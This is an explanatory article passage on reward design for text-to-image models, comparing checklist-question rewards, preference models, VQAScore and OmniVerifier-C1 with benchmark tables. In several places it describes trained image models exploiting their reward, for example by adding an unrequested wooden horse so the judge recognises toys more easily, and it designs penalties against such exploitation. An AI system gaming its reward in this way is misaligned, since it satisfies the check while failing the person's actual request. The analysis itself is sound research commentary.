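Training with both rewards improved FLUX.1-dev by 10.5% on the questions and by 3.5% on PickScore. Its score on Arena-T2I Hard rose from 0.446 to 0.529, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's rose from 0.328 to 0.405. In a blind comparison, people showed a modest preference for the trained version of Stable Diffusion over the original, choosing it in 55.9% of 760 votes.

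On Stable Diffusion, the separate scaling beat a plain sum in only 51.3% of comparisons, so it matters less than these results might suggest. When Ban and colleagues extracted the verdicts on faithfulness alone from the judge's written reasoning, the plain sum won 57.2% to 42.8%. The scaling seems to have made the images look better but follow the prompt less closely.

The rule about failed parents also has a fairly small effect. A policy trained with the rule beat one trained without it in 54.2% of comparisons overall and in 52.5% on faithfulness alone, where one would expect the rule to help most. The faithfulness figure is less certain because the extraction worked for only about 60% to 70% of the judgments.

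### What happened to overall quality

The October paper applies the approach to a much stronger image model, FLUX.2-dev, and has the clearest evidence of a loss in quality. The preference model in this experiment was trained on about five million votes on Arena. The table shows how often two judges preferred each trained version to the original on 1,000 Arena prompts not used in training.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
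|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus questions about unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Final model | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The model trained with only the questions as a reward lost nearly two-thirds of the comparisons. Its images had less detail and sometimes lacked the requested style or scenery. Although the checklists include questions about style, it may be just one item among 18, and if the judge accepts a rough approximation, the model gains little reward by improving on it.

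The first column probably overstates the gains somewhat, because Ban and colleagues compared five stages of each training run on these same prompts and reported the one that did best by Gemini's verdicts. On 791 prompts from another collection, the final model won 60.1% of comparisons, and the advantage of including questions about unrequested additions nearly disappeared (56.3% against 55.6%). Ban and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

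The strongest evidence comes from real users' votes on Arena. The final trained version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202.1, up from 1,132.8 before training. On the usual scale for such scores, this gap implies that people would prefer the trained version about 60% of the time. A similar recipe, with an extra reward for correctly written text, raised the score of Ideogram 4, the best open model on Arena, from 1,204 to 1,223.5, which implies a win rate of about 53% over the original. Each recipe was tested as a whole, so the votes don't show how much of the improvement came from the questions.

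Automatic judges can also give conflicting results. When Ideogram 4's training left out the questions about unrequested additions, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the trained version in 40.1% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 chose it in 57.9%.

### Additions that nobody asked for

Most questions in a checklist drawn from the prompt are about whether things are present, which can encourage an image model to add objects. One prompt called for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained with both the preference reward and the checklist questions also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes the toys easier for a judge to recognize but spoils the idea of the picture.

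For this reason, the October recipe adds 26,213 questions about what an image should leave out. They cover explicit prohibitions, plain backgrounds and styles that the model must keep. The list for a strict prompt always ends with a general question about objects, scenery or decoration that the prompt didn't request.

It would be unfair to apply these questions to a prompt such as "cat in red moccasins", which leaves nearly every detail to the image model. A language model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the extra reward applies only to the 3,140 strict ones. When it applied to every prompt, images lost harmless background detail and the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%. The language model's labels matched human labels on whether a prompt was strict for 89.5% of 400 prompts.

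Some faults became visible only after training. Among 205 failures, Ban and colleagues found many images with meaningless text that the prompt hadn't requested, and many that looked like photographs although the prompt specified another style. They wrote a fixed question for each fault. An image with the fault loses any positive reward from the preference model, but an image without it gets no extra reward, because rewarding images for passing would give the model another target to exploit. When they tried such a reward, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the method that only takes reward away.

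Questions can also cover beauty, for example by asking whether the lighting is consistent or the composition balanced. In the June paper, a checklist with such questions replaced PickScore. It did better on faithfulness but lost narrowly overall, 48.3% to 51.7%. Questions about appearance can therefore work about as well overall as a preference model, but the checklist took about ten times as much computation.

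Ban and colleagues acknowledge that no one has checked the 182,230 training questions by hand. Errors in the questions could affect the reward in the same way for every image, and sampling more images wouldn't remove them.

### One question about the whole prompt

A judge can also answer a single question about whether the image shows what the prompt describes. VQAScore uses the probability of a positive answer as the score. This takes one call per image and avoids the badly written questions a list can contain. Li (2024), in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, found that VQAScore matched human ratings significantly better than CLIPScore. Using VQAScore to pick the best of three to nine images improved human ratings two to three times as much as using PickScore. However, like a holistic judge for text, VQAScore doesn't show which requirement failed.

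*OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches as training rewards. Its judge, also called OmniVerifier-C1, is a trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B that splits the prompt into sub-questions itself and scores the image by the share of them it satisfies. The alternative judge gives the whole image a single true-or-false verdict.

Their argument for the first reward concerns how well it ranks images. Let $q_k$ be the probability that an image satisfies exactly $k$ of $K$ sub-questions. For two images that satisfy different numbers, a perfect true/false judge ranks the better one higher with probability

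$$\frac{2\,q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

because it can separate them only if exactly one is complete. Suppose a prompt has five sub-questions, and 5% of images satisfy all of them, 25% satisfy four, 30% three, 25% two and 15% one. The true/false reward then ranks only 12.5% of such pairs correctly and treats the rest as ties. The share of satisfied sub-questions ranks every pair correctly, but only because the argument defines quality as that share and assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

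The experiment supports the argument fairly well. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check images. UnifiedReward is an existing reward model that gives one graded score for the whole image.

| Reward | Counting | Colours | Position | Attributes on the right object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
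| One true/false verdict | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Share of sub-questions satisfied | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Using the share of sub-questions raised the overall score by 0.11, while using the single verdict raised it by only 0.02. UnifiedReward achieved more than half of the 0.11 gain without any sub-questions, so much of the difference comes from having a graded score. The sub-questions helped most with positions and with matching attributes to the right object, where CLIPScore is weakest. The results for FLUX.1-dev are similar, with an overall score of 0.79 for the sub-questions, 0.74 for UnifiedReward and 0.70 for the single verdict.

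VQAScore would have been a useful addition to this comparison, since its probability is also a graded score from one question. Liu and colleagues measure only how well the images match their prompts, so their scores would not show a loss of visual quality. Their trained models may have lost some, as FLUX.2-dev did when its only reward was the share of "yes" answers.

Some questions are still hard to answer after the prompt is split up. In a second set of experiments, an image model had to draw the path through a maze or complete a small Sudoku grid, and the judge had to solve the puzzle before it could grade the drawing. When the judge also received an image of the correct solution, the trained model's score rose from 67.8 to 85.3 on mazes and from 77.7 to 90.0 on Sudoku. Most prompts, such as one for a red cube on a blue table, have no single correct picture, so the judge has to grade without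 a reference image.
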